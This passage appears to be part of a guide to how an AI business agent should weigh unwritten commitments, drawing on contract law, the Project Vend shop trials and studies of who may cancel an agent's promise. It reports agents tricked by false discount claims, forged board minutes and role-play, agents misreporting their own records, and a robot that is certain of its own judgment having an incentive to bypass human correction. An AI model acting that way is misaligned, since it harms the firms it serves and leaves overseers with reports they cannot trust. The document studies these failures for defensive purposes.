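The main reason was uncertainty. Three years' notice would have been of little use unless the retailer also had to keep ordering "reasonable" quantities at reasonable prices, and the judges had no objective way to work out what those were. Marks and Spencer divided its orders afresh each year without a formula, although Baird's share had stayed between 15.7% and 18.9%. Courts can sometimes fill such a gap, as the House of Lords did in *Hillas v Arcos* (1932). It enforced a vaguely worded option to buy timber because the previous year's contract helped show what mix of timber the parties meant, but Baird had nothing comparable. Lord Justice Mance remarked that the more he heard about how closely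 the two firms had worked together, the less he could see how to put it into contractual terms. A court would also have to write those terms after the cooperation had broken down, when it could no longer look to the parties' behavior for guidance.

The judges also found no intention to be legally bound. English courts normally presume it when two businesses make an express agreement. But anyone who asks a court to infer a contract from conduct must show the inference is necessary, and fails if the parties would or might have acted the same way without a contract. The carton agent faced the same problem, because its eight early winters fitted both a commitment and a leftover budget, and a court finds no contract when the evidence is tied like that.

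Baird made its own case harder by alleging that Marks and Spencer had "deliberately abstained" from an express contract because it wanted more flexibility than a detailed one would allow, and that Baird had gone along with this. The Vice-Chancellor, who gave the leading judgment, didn't think this was conclusive, since a firm might avoid detailed contracts and still intend a general one. But he thought it confirmed the lack of intention to be bound, because firm criteria for quantity and price would have reduced the retailer's flexibility. Lord Justice Judge found it surprising to suggest that Marks and Spencer had impliedly agreed to something it had intentionally avoided agreeing to expressly. Mance pointed out that the firms did make contracts when they wanted them, including one for each season's clothes. He wrote that managements and intentions may change, and that businesspeople without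 contractual protection must know that they may suffer for it.

Baird's argument from reliance failed too. In English law, reliance on a promise works mainly as a defense. Mance cited *Combe v Combe* (1951), in which a wife couldn't sue for the £100 a year her husband had promised her because she had given nothing in return. The High Court of Australia had gone further, but the Court of Appeal decided that only the House of Lords could take English law in that direction. In the carton example, reliance would probably protect the food maker if the supplier sent a £240,000 bill for the 48 past rush orders, but it wouldn't let the supplier sue for early payment.

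A court can count days and rush orders, which gives the carton supplier one advantage over Baird. If she and the buyer exchanged explicit promises on the phone, she might well have a contract, unless their existing one requires changes in writing. If the understanding grew only out of conduct, she would probably lose. Even if she won, a court might award her little more than the cost of borrowing the money for three weeks, so the food maker has more to fear from how she responds than from a lawsuit.

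### What the Post Office owed the people who ran its branches

*Bates* is the best-known English case in which a long relationship created a legal duty. Subpostmasters ran Post Office branches under contract, often after investing heavily in the premises. According to A&O Shearman's *You've got mail* (2019), the case had 550 claimants, most of them subpostmasters. The Post Office had held them responsible for shortfalls in their accounts, but they blamed the shortfalls on defects in its computer system, Horizon.

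The High Court found that these were relational contracts, and that such contracts carry an implied duty of good faith. It listed nine features to look for. The only essential one is that no express term rules the duty out. The other eight describe the parties' relationship. The parties intend a long relationship, and intend to perform with integrity and to collaborate. They may be unable to write down all of their aims. They trust each other, and the work requires a lot of communication and cooperation. One or both may have invested heavily, and the relationship may be exclusive.

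Good faith here required each side to be honest and also to avoid conduct that reasonable and honest people would regard as commercially unacceptable. The subpostmasters had asked for 21 implied terms, and the judge found that 17 followed from this duty, after narrowing two of them. He accepted three more, one in a reduced form, because the contracts would not work without them. These included a term that Horizon should be reasonably fit for purpose. He rejected the last, a time limit on recovering shortfalls, because it was merely desirable.

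Baird's relationship with Marks and Spencer had also been long, close and based on trust. But the subpostmasters had continuing contracts to which a court could attach a duty, while Baird had only its seasonal orders. A duty of good faith also governs how a party uses its powers, so it wouldn't have helped the judges decide how many garments Marks and Spencer had to buy.

English judges have become more cautious since *Bates*. In *Good Faith; Bad Law?*, Butler (2026) calls that case the probable "high water mark" of the doctrine. Butler objects that sorting contracts into relational and ordinary ones could make a large duty depend on whether a contract lasted one day more or less. In 2022 Lord Justice Coulson described an "avalanche" of claimants trying to show that their contracts were relational, but said few had succeeded.

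Another such claim failed in August 2026. Svella, a contractor building fiber-optic networks for Virgin Media, argued that Virgin Media had broken a duty of good faith by reducing its work and trying to force it out. Solicitors Journal's *Svella Connect v Virgin Media* reports that the main contracts ran to more than 200 pages, guaranteed no work, and allowed Virgin Media to end them at will. The judge found no gap for an implied duty to fill. *Another blow to the “relational contract”* (2026), a note by 4 Pump Court, the chambers that represented Virgin Media, explains that he treated necessity as decisive and the nine features only as a "sense check".

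But the decisions are mixed. In *Ellis v John Benson* (2025), twenty former franchisees of a driving school won an argument based on good faith, although nobody accused the owner of dishonesty. The judge decided that his overbearing behavior was enough to breach the duty of good faith. Butler, who represented the school, reports that the Court of Appeal has given permission to appeal.

To decide whether a contract contains extra duties, an agent should look for a question that the contract leaves open. Trust, long service and frequent phone calls aren't enough. The carton contract gives the food maker 30 days to pay, and English courts don't imply a term on a subject the parties have already covered. Even if the contract carried a duty of good faith, using the full 30 days would rarely be commercially unacceptable. Ending the early payments without warning while still asking for free rush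 orders would look worse.

### Favors that merchants don't want courts to enforce

Legal scholar Lisa Bernstein found that merchants often prefer to keep the law out of their everyday dealings. For *Merchant Law in a Merchant Court* (1996), she studied the National Grain and Feed Association, a trade body whose members take their disputes to panels of other merchants.

While two merchants are on good terms, they forgive late deliveries and adjust deals when something goes wrong. Bernstein calls the standards they follow relationship-preserving norms. Once they have fallen out and don't expect to deal with each other again, they follow what she calls end-game norms, which mostly match the written terms. The association's arbitrators applied the written terms and trade rules strictly, and generally refused to let earlier leniency change them.

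This can make merchants more generous, because they can forgive one late delivery without losing the right to reject the next. If arbitrators treated every favor as a waiver, careful merchants would grant fewer. Bernstein therefore criticized the Code's use of past conduct. A court that follows the Code may take the norms of a healthy relationship and impose them after the relationship has ended, which neither side wanted.

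An agent can also err by treating every favor as a duty. Suppose the supplier once stores a delivery for an extra day because the food maker's warehouse is full. If the food maker's agent records this as an obligation and cites it the next time, the supplier will learn not to do the food maker small favors. The agent would also keep repeating help that the food maker meant to give only once.

Jody Kraus and Steven Walt replied in *In Defense of the Incorporation Strategy* (2000), which supports reading custom into contracts. They argue that courts should minimize the combined cost of writing contracts and of misinterpreting them. Custom saves people from spelling out what everyone in the trade knows, and Bernstein's evidence doesn't show that judges' mistakes cost more than this saves. Merchants who prefer literal terms can also opt out. The grain merchants did roughly that, but they had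 detailed trade rules and expert arbitrators, which most businesses lack.

An American case shows how a strictly literal court could harm a business that relies on custom. Nanakuli, a paving firm in Hawaii, had a written contract to buy asphalt at Shell's posted price on the day of delivery. When prices rose, suppliers on the island customarily kept charging the old price for work that a paver had already bid on, and Shell had twice done this for Nanakuli. In 1974, after a change of managers, Shell raised its price from $44 to $76 a ton and refused to follow the custom. A federal appeals court sided with Nanakuli in 1981 because a jury could reasonably find that the custom qualified the written price.

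An agent doesn't need to settle this dispute to act well. The food maker wants to keep the supplier, so the agent should follow relationship-preserving norms in its everyday dealings. It can do so without recording each favor as something the firm owes.

### Understandings the agent should not keep

Some illegal arrangements look like good relational contracts. Suppose the food maker and a rival across town haven't hired each other's staff for ten years. Neither has written this down, both pass up good candidates, and both benefit from lower wages. An agent looking for conduct that gives up something now for a later benefit would find it in the hiring records. The calculation that favored early payment would probably favor this arrangement too. An agent that simulated bargaining would also approve it if it counted only the two firms' gains and left out the workers.

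Competition authorities treat many such agreements as cartels. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for conduct that included agreeing not to poach each other's employees. Competitors who fix prices or divide up customers also break the law in Britain, the European Union and the United States, even if they write nothing down.

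The carton arrangement could conceal a bribe. If the supplier had been paying for the buyer's holidays in return for early payment, the payment dates and missing charges would be the same. A Christmas hamper is probably ordinary hospitality, but under Britain's Bribery Act 2010 the buyer could commit an offense by accepting holidays in return for improperly favoring the supplier. Favoritism can be harder to recognize because it may involve no payment. A manager may have an understanding that his friends' firms hear about contracts first. This benefits him and his friends at his employer's expense.

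*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, explains that under American agency law, an agent has to obey only lawful instructions and should tell the principal when it declines one. An old understanding deserves no more obedience than an instruction does. An agent that suspects an understanding is unlawful should stop acting on it and alert someone who can investigate, preferably not the manager who made it.

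Lawful understandings can lapse. If a company with plenty of cash bought the carton maker, the early payments would no longer serve their purpose. If the supplier had already started charging for rush orders, the food maker would have little reason to keep paying early. Under section 2-309 of the Code, either side can normally end an open-ended supply contract by giving reasonable notice. English courts look at the particular contract to decide whether to imply such a right, and Mondaq's *Right to terminate a trade mark licence on reasonable notice* covers a February 2026 appeal about when they may do so. Even if no law requires notice, the supplier will need time to find the money elsewhere.

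The person who made a promise may also have had no authority to make it. The old buyer promised in the car park to wait two weeks if the supplier's press broke down. A purchasing manager can usually agree payment dates, but may not have the authority to risk two weeks of production. The promise could still bind the food maker if it had led the supplier to believe that he had this authority, for example by letting him settle every other term for eight years. Lawyers call this apparent authority. It has to come from something the firm did, so the buyer's own assurance that he could speak for the firm wouldn't be enough.

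If he had neither kind of authority, the food maker has no legal duty to wait. But the owner has let her breakdown insurance lapse because she believed him. The food maker can honor the promise anyway, or tell her promptly that it won't, while she can still renew the policy.

### How an agent's own conduct can bind the firm

The agent can also create commitments of its own. AI agents aren't legal persons, so courts tend to hold the organization that uses them responsible. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. The tribunal understood the airline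 to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument.

Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents fit agency law badly. Traditionally, one principal instructs one agent and bears the consequences of what that agent does within its authority, including mistakes. But an AI agent's behavior depends on the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the developer and the user, so it can be hard to show which of them caused a failure. This matters a great deal if the food maker wants to recover its losses from a software company, but less to a carton supplier who has received a confirmation in the food maker's name. Cheong and colleagues note that an agent's messages can lead outsiders to rely on them.

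Counterparties may also rely on what the agent tolerates. Suppose a food maker's contract requires cartons by 8 a.m., and its agent accepts 20 deliveries at 10 a.m. because production doesn't start until noon. Then production moves to 9 a.m., and the food maker wants to reject the next late delivery. In New York, the supplier could argue that 20 acceptances without objection amount to a course of performance, and that the food maker waived the 8 a.m. deadline. The food maker could reply that no employee knew about the late deliveries. Courts haven't settled how much an AI agent's records count as its user's knowledge, but this reply would be harder to defend when the food maker's system had logged and accepted every late delivery.

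The food maker could probably restore the deadline by giving notice, unless the supplier had relied on the later time, perhaps by giving up an early delivery slot. A better approach is for the agent to say, the first few times a supplier is late, that it is making an exception and the deadline still stands. An agent that tolerates lateness from all 300 suppliers could weaken the deadline in every contract before anyone notices.

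### An order for the checks

Once the agent has good reason to think an understanding exists and has checked any claim it can't find in the records, it can work through these questions in order.

1. Would keeping it involve a cartel, a bribe, favoritism or anything else unlawful or improper? If so, stop and alert someone independent of whoever made it.
2. Has it lapsed because its purpose has gone, one side has ended it, or the other side has stopped doing its part?
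3. Did the person who made it have authority, or did the organization lead the other side to think so?
4. What do the written terms provide on the same subject, and do they restrict unwritten agreements or later changes?
5. Which country's law applies, and would a court there enforce a promise or a pattern of conduct like this one? Ask a lawyer if the answer is unclear and the stakes are high.
6. If no court would enforce it, has the other side relied on it anyway? If so, treat it as binding in honor, and don't end it without a decision from someone with authority and fair warning to the other side.
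7. If nobody has relied on it, treat it as a favor that either side may stop.

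## Checking who may claim, change or cancel a commitment

An agent that is willing to honor unwritten commitments will be told about some that nobody made. A customer can easily write "Your predecessor always gave us 5% off", and the claim is hard to check because the predecessor has usually left. Someone with no right to cancel a commitment can just as easily write "don't bother with that any more".

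### What a claim is worth when the speaker gains from it

Suppose the carton supplier emails the agent in November to say that the old buyer always accepted a 5% surcharge on winter orders. Until then, the agent had put the chance of such an arrangement at 10%. If the arrangement exists, the supplier would mention it 90% of the time. What the email proves then depends on q, the chance that she would send it even if there were no arrangement:

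P(arrangement | claim) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × q).

If she would almost never invent one (q = 1%), the email raises the probability to 91%. If q is 30%, the probability rises only to 25%, and if q is 90%, it stays at 10%.

q rises with what she stands to gain and falls with what she would lose if caught. It also rises once people hear that the agent pays whoever asks, so a trusting agent will receive more false claims over time.

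Someone who emails an agent about a promise made over the phone may be sincere but wrong, or her own AI agent may have sent the email. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) analyzes simulated trading in which 84.5% of the agents' false claims concerned past actions, including 137 about payments and 70 about transfers of goods. Agents could have checked every payment claim against a ledger, and 73% of those claims came within a simulated day of a valid reading of it. They had no tool for checking the transfer claims, because the inventory showed only current stock. A promise made over the phone is more like the transfers, since the agent has no record to look up.

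A claim deserves more weight if it goes against the speaker's interests. If the supplier writes that she waived the rush charges because the buyer paid early, she is admitting that the waivers are her half of a bargain. That gives the food maker grounds to expect more free rush orders next year. Someone inventing a promise would probably leave out such an admission.

Past conduct can also count for or against a claim. If the buyer always accepted a surcharge, eight winters of invoices should show it. Suppose a real surcharge would be missing from them only 5% of the time. An agent that gave the claim a 25% chance of being true should then lower that to below 2% if it finds no surcharge. Finding a match is weaker evidence than finding a mismatch, because the supplier has the same invoices and can invent a promise that fits them. For example, she could say that the buyer had promised to pay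 early for another ten years, and his past payment dates would look the same whether he had or not.

The retired buyer is a better source because he has little to gain. If he would confirm a real arrangement 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, his "yes" raises the probability that the arrangement is real from 25% to 86%. The agent should call him on a number from the food maker's own files and, before mentioning any surcharge, ask what he and the supplier had agreed. His confirmation would be weaker evidence if the supplier was paying for his holidays.

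Verifying a sender's identity doesn't verify the sender's claims. *PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between AI agents, points out that a digital signature proves who sent a message, but the sender is the party whose claims are in doubt. Even a genuine approval can mislead if the action's name doesn't match what the action did. For example, a person may have approved an action named "refund-81-approved" that only read a file.

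Labeling a claim as unverified may not be enough either. In *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026), AI reviewers judged requests using written criteria, a fact sheet from the organization's records and a note marked as the customer's own words. In some notes, the customer claimed that a supervisor had approved the request. The reviewers were supposed to base their decisions on the verified facts, but they could still favor an unverified claim that arrived separately.

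### How customers talked an AI shopkeeper into giveaways

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety testing firm, to put one of its Claude models in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, and many of them immediately tried to make it misbehave.

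Logan Graham, who leads the team that stress-tests Anthropic's models, says in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that a team member got $200 out of Claudius by falsely telling it that it had earlier committed to a discount. Another employee claimed to be Anthropic's "preeminent legal influencer" and got a 10% discount code for followers, according to an Anthropic video transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*. When someone mentioned the code while buying something expensive, Claudius gave the "influencer" a free tungsten cube. Other employees then said they were influencers too.

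Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius issued numerous discount codes and let many customers use them to lower prices it had already quoted. An employee asked why it offered staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it offered them again. The shop lost money, most steeply when Claudius bought metal cubes and priced them below cost, so false claims explain only part of the loss.

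Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too quick to agree. Claudius was also unreliable about its own past. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. An agent that makes such errors can't rely on its memory to check whether it promised someone a discount.

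For a second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, gave Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, and showed it what each item had cost. It also added an AI "CEO", Seymour Cash, to supervise it. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to the December report, also called *Project Vend* (2025). But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of its CEO, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. A simpler change, requiring Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them, helped more. The staff had also begun to tire of asking for deals.

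Claudius still believed people who offered no evidence. During a vote on the CEO's name, an employee said their whole part of the organization had chosen "Big Dawg", which a colleague named Mihir had suggested. Claudius accepted the claim and later announced that Mihir was the actual CEO.

The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a three-week trial in the paper's newsroom. The AI agent, Claudius, started with $1,000 and refused to buy a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, after which it announced two hours of free goods. Another cited a company rule that didn't exist and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought the PlayStation and gave it away, and by then it was more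 than $1,000 in the red.

The Journal then tried the newer version, with Seymour in charge. A reporter posted forged minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Seymour's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius warned Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated. Seymour asked that one of four named colleagues confirm the meeting, and told Claudius to accept no directives until then. This was a good response, but after more discussion with Claudius, Seymour accepted the coup and everything became free again, although the Journal mentions no confirmation from any of the four.

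Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agents' context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, may have filled up and made them lose track of their rules. Graham also said this model had fewer guardrails than the public version of Claude. Whatever the cause, noticing the forgery didn't protect the shop. A request for confirmation works only if something outside the conversation, such as the payment system, blocks the change until confirmation arrives.

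A later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, did better against a forgery. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that a Fortune editor used Claude to write a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff and called a request officially sanctioned. Vendo rejected it. But the letter seems to have supported a request for goods that Vendo would have refused anyway, so the rejection is weak evidence of how an agent would treat a plausible claim to an old discount. Vendo also recorded orders as filled when they weren't, so its notes could have misled anyone checking them.

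Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, but it is less clear what a firm owes a customer who talked its chatbot into a deal. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a social media post about a small British business whose customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to give an 80% discount. The business canceled the order, worth thousands of pounds. Whether it could cancel may depend on apparent authority, as with the buyer's promise in the car park.

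Most of the people in these trials were playing a game, and nobody's business depended on staying on good terms with Claudius. A carton supplier who wants orders next year has more reason to be honest. But she also knows the old buyer's habits, so she could tell a much more convincing false story than the one about the Soviet vending machine.

### Whose word can cancel a promise

Checking a cancellation also means checking that the person has the right to cancel, since even an honest person may not. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, call that right standing. Suppose an agent has promised Alice that it will book a room once a meeting's agenda is final. Alice has standing over that promise, as does anyone she has named to decide about it and anyone the operator's policy allows to release it. Her manager doesn't have standing just by outranking her, but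 a junior colleague does if Alice put them in charge of the booking.

Wei and colleagues tested whether agents follow this rule in 1,440 scripted episodes, each set in a company chat channel.

1. An employee asks the shared assistant to do something once a condition holds, and the assistant agrees in words that the script supplies.
2. After some unrelated chat, someone tries to cancel the request, directly or with a hint. In other versions they report that the employee has canceled it, or say that the task is impossible. Sometimes nobody says anything about it.
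3. One or 20 steps later, an automatic message announces that the condition holds, and the assistant has to act, drop the task or check.

The speaker could be the employee, a delegate they had named, their manager, another colleague or a bot. If the assistant messaged the employee to check, it got a truthful reply. In half the episodes, the assistant's instructions included a policy on who may cancel.

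An agent can drop a promise because someone with no right to cancel it says to, or carry one out after the person it was made to has cancelled it. A test needs to measure both errors, because an agent could avoid the first by never dropping a promise and the second by dropping every promise.

Without a policy, the larger models tended to make the first error. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs after a colleague canceled it directly, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89%. When the manager canceled, they dropped it in 100% and 97% of runs, though without a policy it is debatable whether that was wrong. Some of gpt-6.1-sol's drops happened because it lacked information it needed, not because it obeyed the cancellation. One of the six tasks in the main test was to post an announcement, but the script never supplied the text. The model asked for it, got no useful answer and never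 posted, which accounts for up to 17 of the 83 percentage points.

Smaller models tended to make the second error. Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the task in 69% of runs where the person who had asked for it canceled it directly. In one transcript it replied, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday", and then booked the room a few turns later, when the agenda was final.

Rank mattered most when the message was ambiguous. gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise after 86% of hints from a manager but 22% of hints from a colleague. When a colleague reported that Alice had canceled, the model asked her 89% of the time, but it never asked when her manager reported the same thing.

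Almost every model was also easy to fool after a genuine cancellation. If Alice canceled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in 67% to 100% of runs. Most did so immediately, without waiting for the agenda. The sixth, gpt-6.1-sol, obeyed in 8%.

### What a written rule and a ledger each repaired

Under the one-paragraph policy, only the person who made a request, or someone they had named, could cancel it. A manager had no automatic right to do so. The assistant had to check any other cancellation with the requester, and tell them if their delegate canceled. This mostly fixed the larger models' deference. Overall, gpt-6.1-sol dropped promises without asking 28% of the time after a direct message or hint from someone without standing, and the policy reduced this to 1%.

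The same policy paragraph did little to help models that forgot cancellations. Qwen3.5-9B carried out promises it had been released from in 62% of runs with the policy and 67% without it. For gpt-6-luna, the rate rose from 21% without the policy to 49% with it.

Wei and colleagues gave the models accurate notes about the promise to find out what information was missing. A note recording whom the assistant owed made the models less likely to wrongly drop promises, but it made three of them more likely to carry out promises they had been released from, because the note still read "open commitment" after Alice had canceled. Adding a line on whether the promise was still open cut the rate of carrying out released promises from 37% to 3% for gpt-6-luna and from 74% to 32% for Gemma-4-12B.

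No one will give a working agent perfect notes, so Wei and colleagues had five of the models keep their own ledger of promises. Each entry recorded the promise, the person owed, its status and who last changed it, and the agent saw the ledger after every message. The researchers left out gpt-6.1-sol because it never carried out a released promise. The last four columns of the table give the share of episodes that each model handled correctly. In some episodes, that required telling the person owed why the model had dropped the promise.

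| Model | Carried out a released promise, no policy | Same, with a ledger | Correct with neither | Correct with policy | Correct with ledger | Correct with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 6% | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 0% | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 4% | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 24% | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% | 0% | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |
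| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% | not tested | 50% | 81% | not tested | not tested |

The ledger caused a new problem when models used it without the policy. In 42% to 85% of runs, they recorded cancellations as valid when they came from people with no standing to cancel, and then acted on those entries. Gemma's rate of wrongly dropping promises, after subtracting promises it would have dropped anyway, rose from 11% to 55%. A ledger helps an agent stick to what it has recorded, but doesn't help it judge whose word to record. The ledger and the policy worked better together in all five models, although only gpt-6-luna's gain over the policy alone was clearly larger than the margin of error.

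More reasoning doesn't replace the policy. When Wei and colleagues let Gemma think before acting, it carried out promises it had been released from in 9% of runs instead of 53%, but without the policy it wrongly dropped promises more often.

The episodes were synthetic and in English. Only the person who had made the request answered questions. Some of the larger models waited for a reply from a colleague who couldn't give one, so the results probably understate how well these models handle factual claims. Most runs used a single sample with reasoning off or low. All the promises were explicit, and the first entry was already filled in for the ledger tests.

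### When the promise itself was never written down

The carton agent has no such entry, so it must infer that the food maker promised something, what the promise was, and whom the food maker owes. If it correctly identified the person owed 80% of the time and failed whenever it didn't, even gpt-6-luna's 83% would fall to about 66%. A wrong guess in the ledger would also do lasting damage, because the agent would keep treating it as settled.

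Identifying who is owed a commitment is harder when the counterparty is a company. The supplier's finance director relies on the January cash, but the sales director waives the rush charges and may see this as being in return for early payment. If the finance director writes that she doesn't need the money early this year and the agent pays later, the sales director might start charging for rush orders. The agent can reasonably treat the company as the party owed and accept a release from anyone the company allows to settle payment terms, but it should ask whether the release affects the rush charges.

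Also, only the party who is owed a promise can release the other from it. The supplier owes the food maker free rush orders, so the food maker can release her from those. Only she can release the food maker from paying early, however senior the person at the food maker who gives the instruction. The food maker's controller can decide to end the arrangement after fair warning, but an instruction to take the full 30 days to pay doesn't release the company from its promise.

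Unwritten cancellations are in one respect easier to check than unwritten promises. The agent can usually believe the supplier if she says she has released the food maker from its promise, because she loses by saying so. If she denies it, the agent has less reason to trust her, but paying early for another winter costs only £4,000.

She might also end the arrangement without sending any message. If she starts charging for rush orders, she may be ending it, or the charge may be a billing error. Wei and colleagues' agents never faced this ambiguity, because someone always canceled in words.

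In practice, the agent's response should depend on the kind of message it receives.

- If the supplier claims an old promise, such as the 5% surcharge, the agent should look for the traces it ought to have left and ask the retired buyer. It should tell her that it is checking, and neither pay the surcharge nor deny the promise until it has an answer.
- If someone in the food maker's accounts department says that the supplier no longer needs early payment, the agent should ask her through a contact it already has. Until she replies, it should keep paying early. It should do the same when the report comes from a senior manager.
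- If someone says that a company with plenty of cash has bought the supplier, the agent should check this with a source the speaker doesn't control. If it is true and the reason for paying early has gone, the agent should tell the supplier before it stops. None of the six models managed the full sequence of checking, dropping and explaining in more than 22% of the episodes where a factual claim was true.
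- If the supplier cancels directly, the agent should confirm that the message is genuine and that the sender can speak for her company on payment terms. Then it should record the release, with the sender's name and the date, so that it doesn't carry on from habit.
- If anyone later says to go ahead after all, the agent should check their standing just as carefully as it would for a cancellation.

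## Choosing whether to act, ask or hand the decision to a person

Checking doesn't always settle the matter before the next invoice arrives. Suppose the agent hasn't yet reached the retired carton buyer, and the payment records leave an even chance that he was keeping a commitment. The agent can act, either by taking the full 30 days to pay or by continuing to pay as before. It can ask someone for the missing fact. Or it can hand the decision to a person with authority, which is the right course when the facts are clear but someone must still decide whether the firm will keep its word.

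### What a question is worth

Let p be the chance that the commitment exists. If the agent starts paying on day 30, the food maker gains £4,000 a year if there is no commitment. If there is one, it loses the £26,000 a year that the arrangement is worth. Carrying on as before is the baseline, so it is worth 0. Asking takes £200 of people's time. Assume for now that the answer is always right, so the agent pays later only when doing so is safe. Then

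paying later = 4,000 × (1 − p) − 26,000 × p

asking = 4,000 × (1 − p) − 200.

| Chance of a commitment | Pay later | Carry on | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | £3,850 | 0 | £3,780 | Pay later |
| 5% | £2,500 | 0 | £3,600 | Ask |
| 13% | £100 | 0 | £3,280 | Ask |
| 50% | −£11,000 | 0 | £1,800 | Ask |
| 90% | −£23,000 | 0 | £200 | Ask |
| 98% | −£25,400 | 0 | −£120 | Carry on |

Asking is best for any p between about 0.8% and 95%. The range is wide because the £200 cost of asking is small compared with the cost of either mistake. Asking is most useful when p is about 13%, because there the agent has no good reason to prefer paying later to carrying on. At 50% it already knows that carrying on is much safer, so asking is less useful.

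DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule in general form. An agent should act on its own judgment only if its chance of being right is above

1 − (cost of asking / cost of being wrong).

To pay later without asking, the carton agent would have to be 99.2% sure that there was no commitment. It could carry on without asking if it were only 95% sure that there was one, because wrongly carrying on would cost £4,000, while wrongly paying later would cost £26,000.

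### When the answer is late, wrong or self-interested

The retired buyer may never reply. If he replies with probability a, and the agent carries on as before when he doesn't, then at p = 0.5 asking is worth £2,000 × a − £200, so the agent should call him if the chance of a reply is above 10%. But if the agent takes silence as permission to pay on day 30, it makes a choice with an expected loss of £11,000 each time he doesn't reply.

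People also give wrong answers. Let m be the chance that the person says there is no commitment when there is one, and f the chance that they report a commitment that doesn't exist. If the agent does whatever the answer implies,

asking = 4,000 × (1 − p) × (1 − f) − 26,000 × p × m − 200.

With even odds and both error rates at 10%, the value of asking falls from £1,800 to £300. If both rates exceed 12%, the agent would do better to carry on without asking.

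Denying a real arrangement is more expensive than inventing one, so the direction of a person's bias matters. A supplier who never denies a real arrangement but invents one 30% of the time gives answers worth £1,200. A manager with a bonus for cutting payment costs might never invent an arrangement but deny a real one 30% of the time, and following that manager's answers would lose £2,100. The agent can correct for this if it knows about the bonus. When such a manager says no, there is still a 23% chance that the commitment exists, which is high enough to justify carrying on until someone else confirms.

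Suppose the manager gets 300 of these questions a week. At 15 minutes each, they take 75 hours, or about two full-time jobs. If false alarms tire him so much that he dismisses a third of the real commitments, asking loses about £2,500 each time. The agent should therefore ask the most valuable questions first and put everything it needs from one person into a single conversation. Meanwhile, it can carry on with the rest.

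### Why an uncertain agent should defer

The formal case for deferring comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a rough idea of it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, in which case the human can either allow it or switch the robot off. A rational human allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting then gives the robot the good outcomes without the bad ones, and it beats the next best option by the smaller of these two amounts:

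- the chance that U is positive, times its average value when it is
- the chance that U is negative, times the average loss when it is.

For the cartons at even odds, these are 0.5 × £4,000 = £2,000 and 0.5 × £26,000 = £13,000. The smaller, £2,000, is what asking was worth before subtracting its £200 cost.

A robot that is certain about U, the value of its action to the human, gains nothing by waiting and has an incentive to bypass any human who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should leave a robot as uncertain as the evidence warrants, because too little uncertainty makes it hard to correct and too much makes it useless.

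The argument also holds only if the human is competent. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't give the child an off switch. In the paper's model of human error, people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. That is optimistic for a manager with 300 questions to clear, who may give a £26,000 mistake no more attention than any other question.

Always waiting for a person's approval can also fail, less obviously, when the agent knows things the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that deletes files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is old or modern. Running old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while running modern code is worth −5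 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always waits for a yes or no, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only with modern code, the average rises to 1.75.

This isn't a good reason for a business agent to skip the question. In the game, both players want exactly the same thing and know all the payoffs, and no firm can assume either of these about its agent. Garber and colleagues also show that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. The carton agent can do that, so it should send the controller the payment dates, the missing rush charges and an estimate of what each choice would cost, not just a request to approve a payment.

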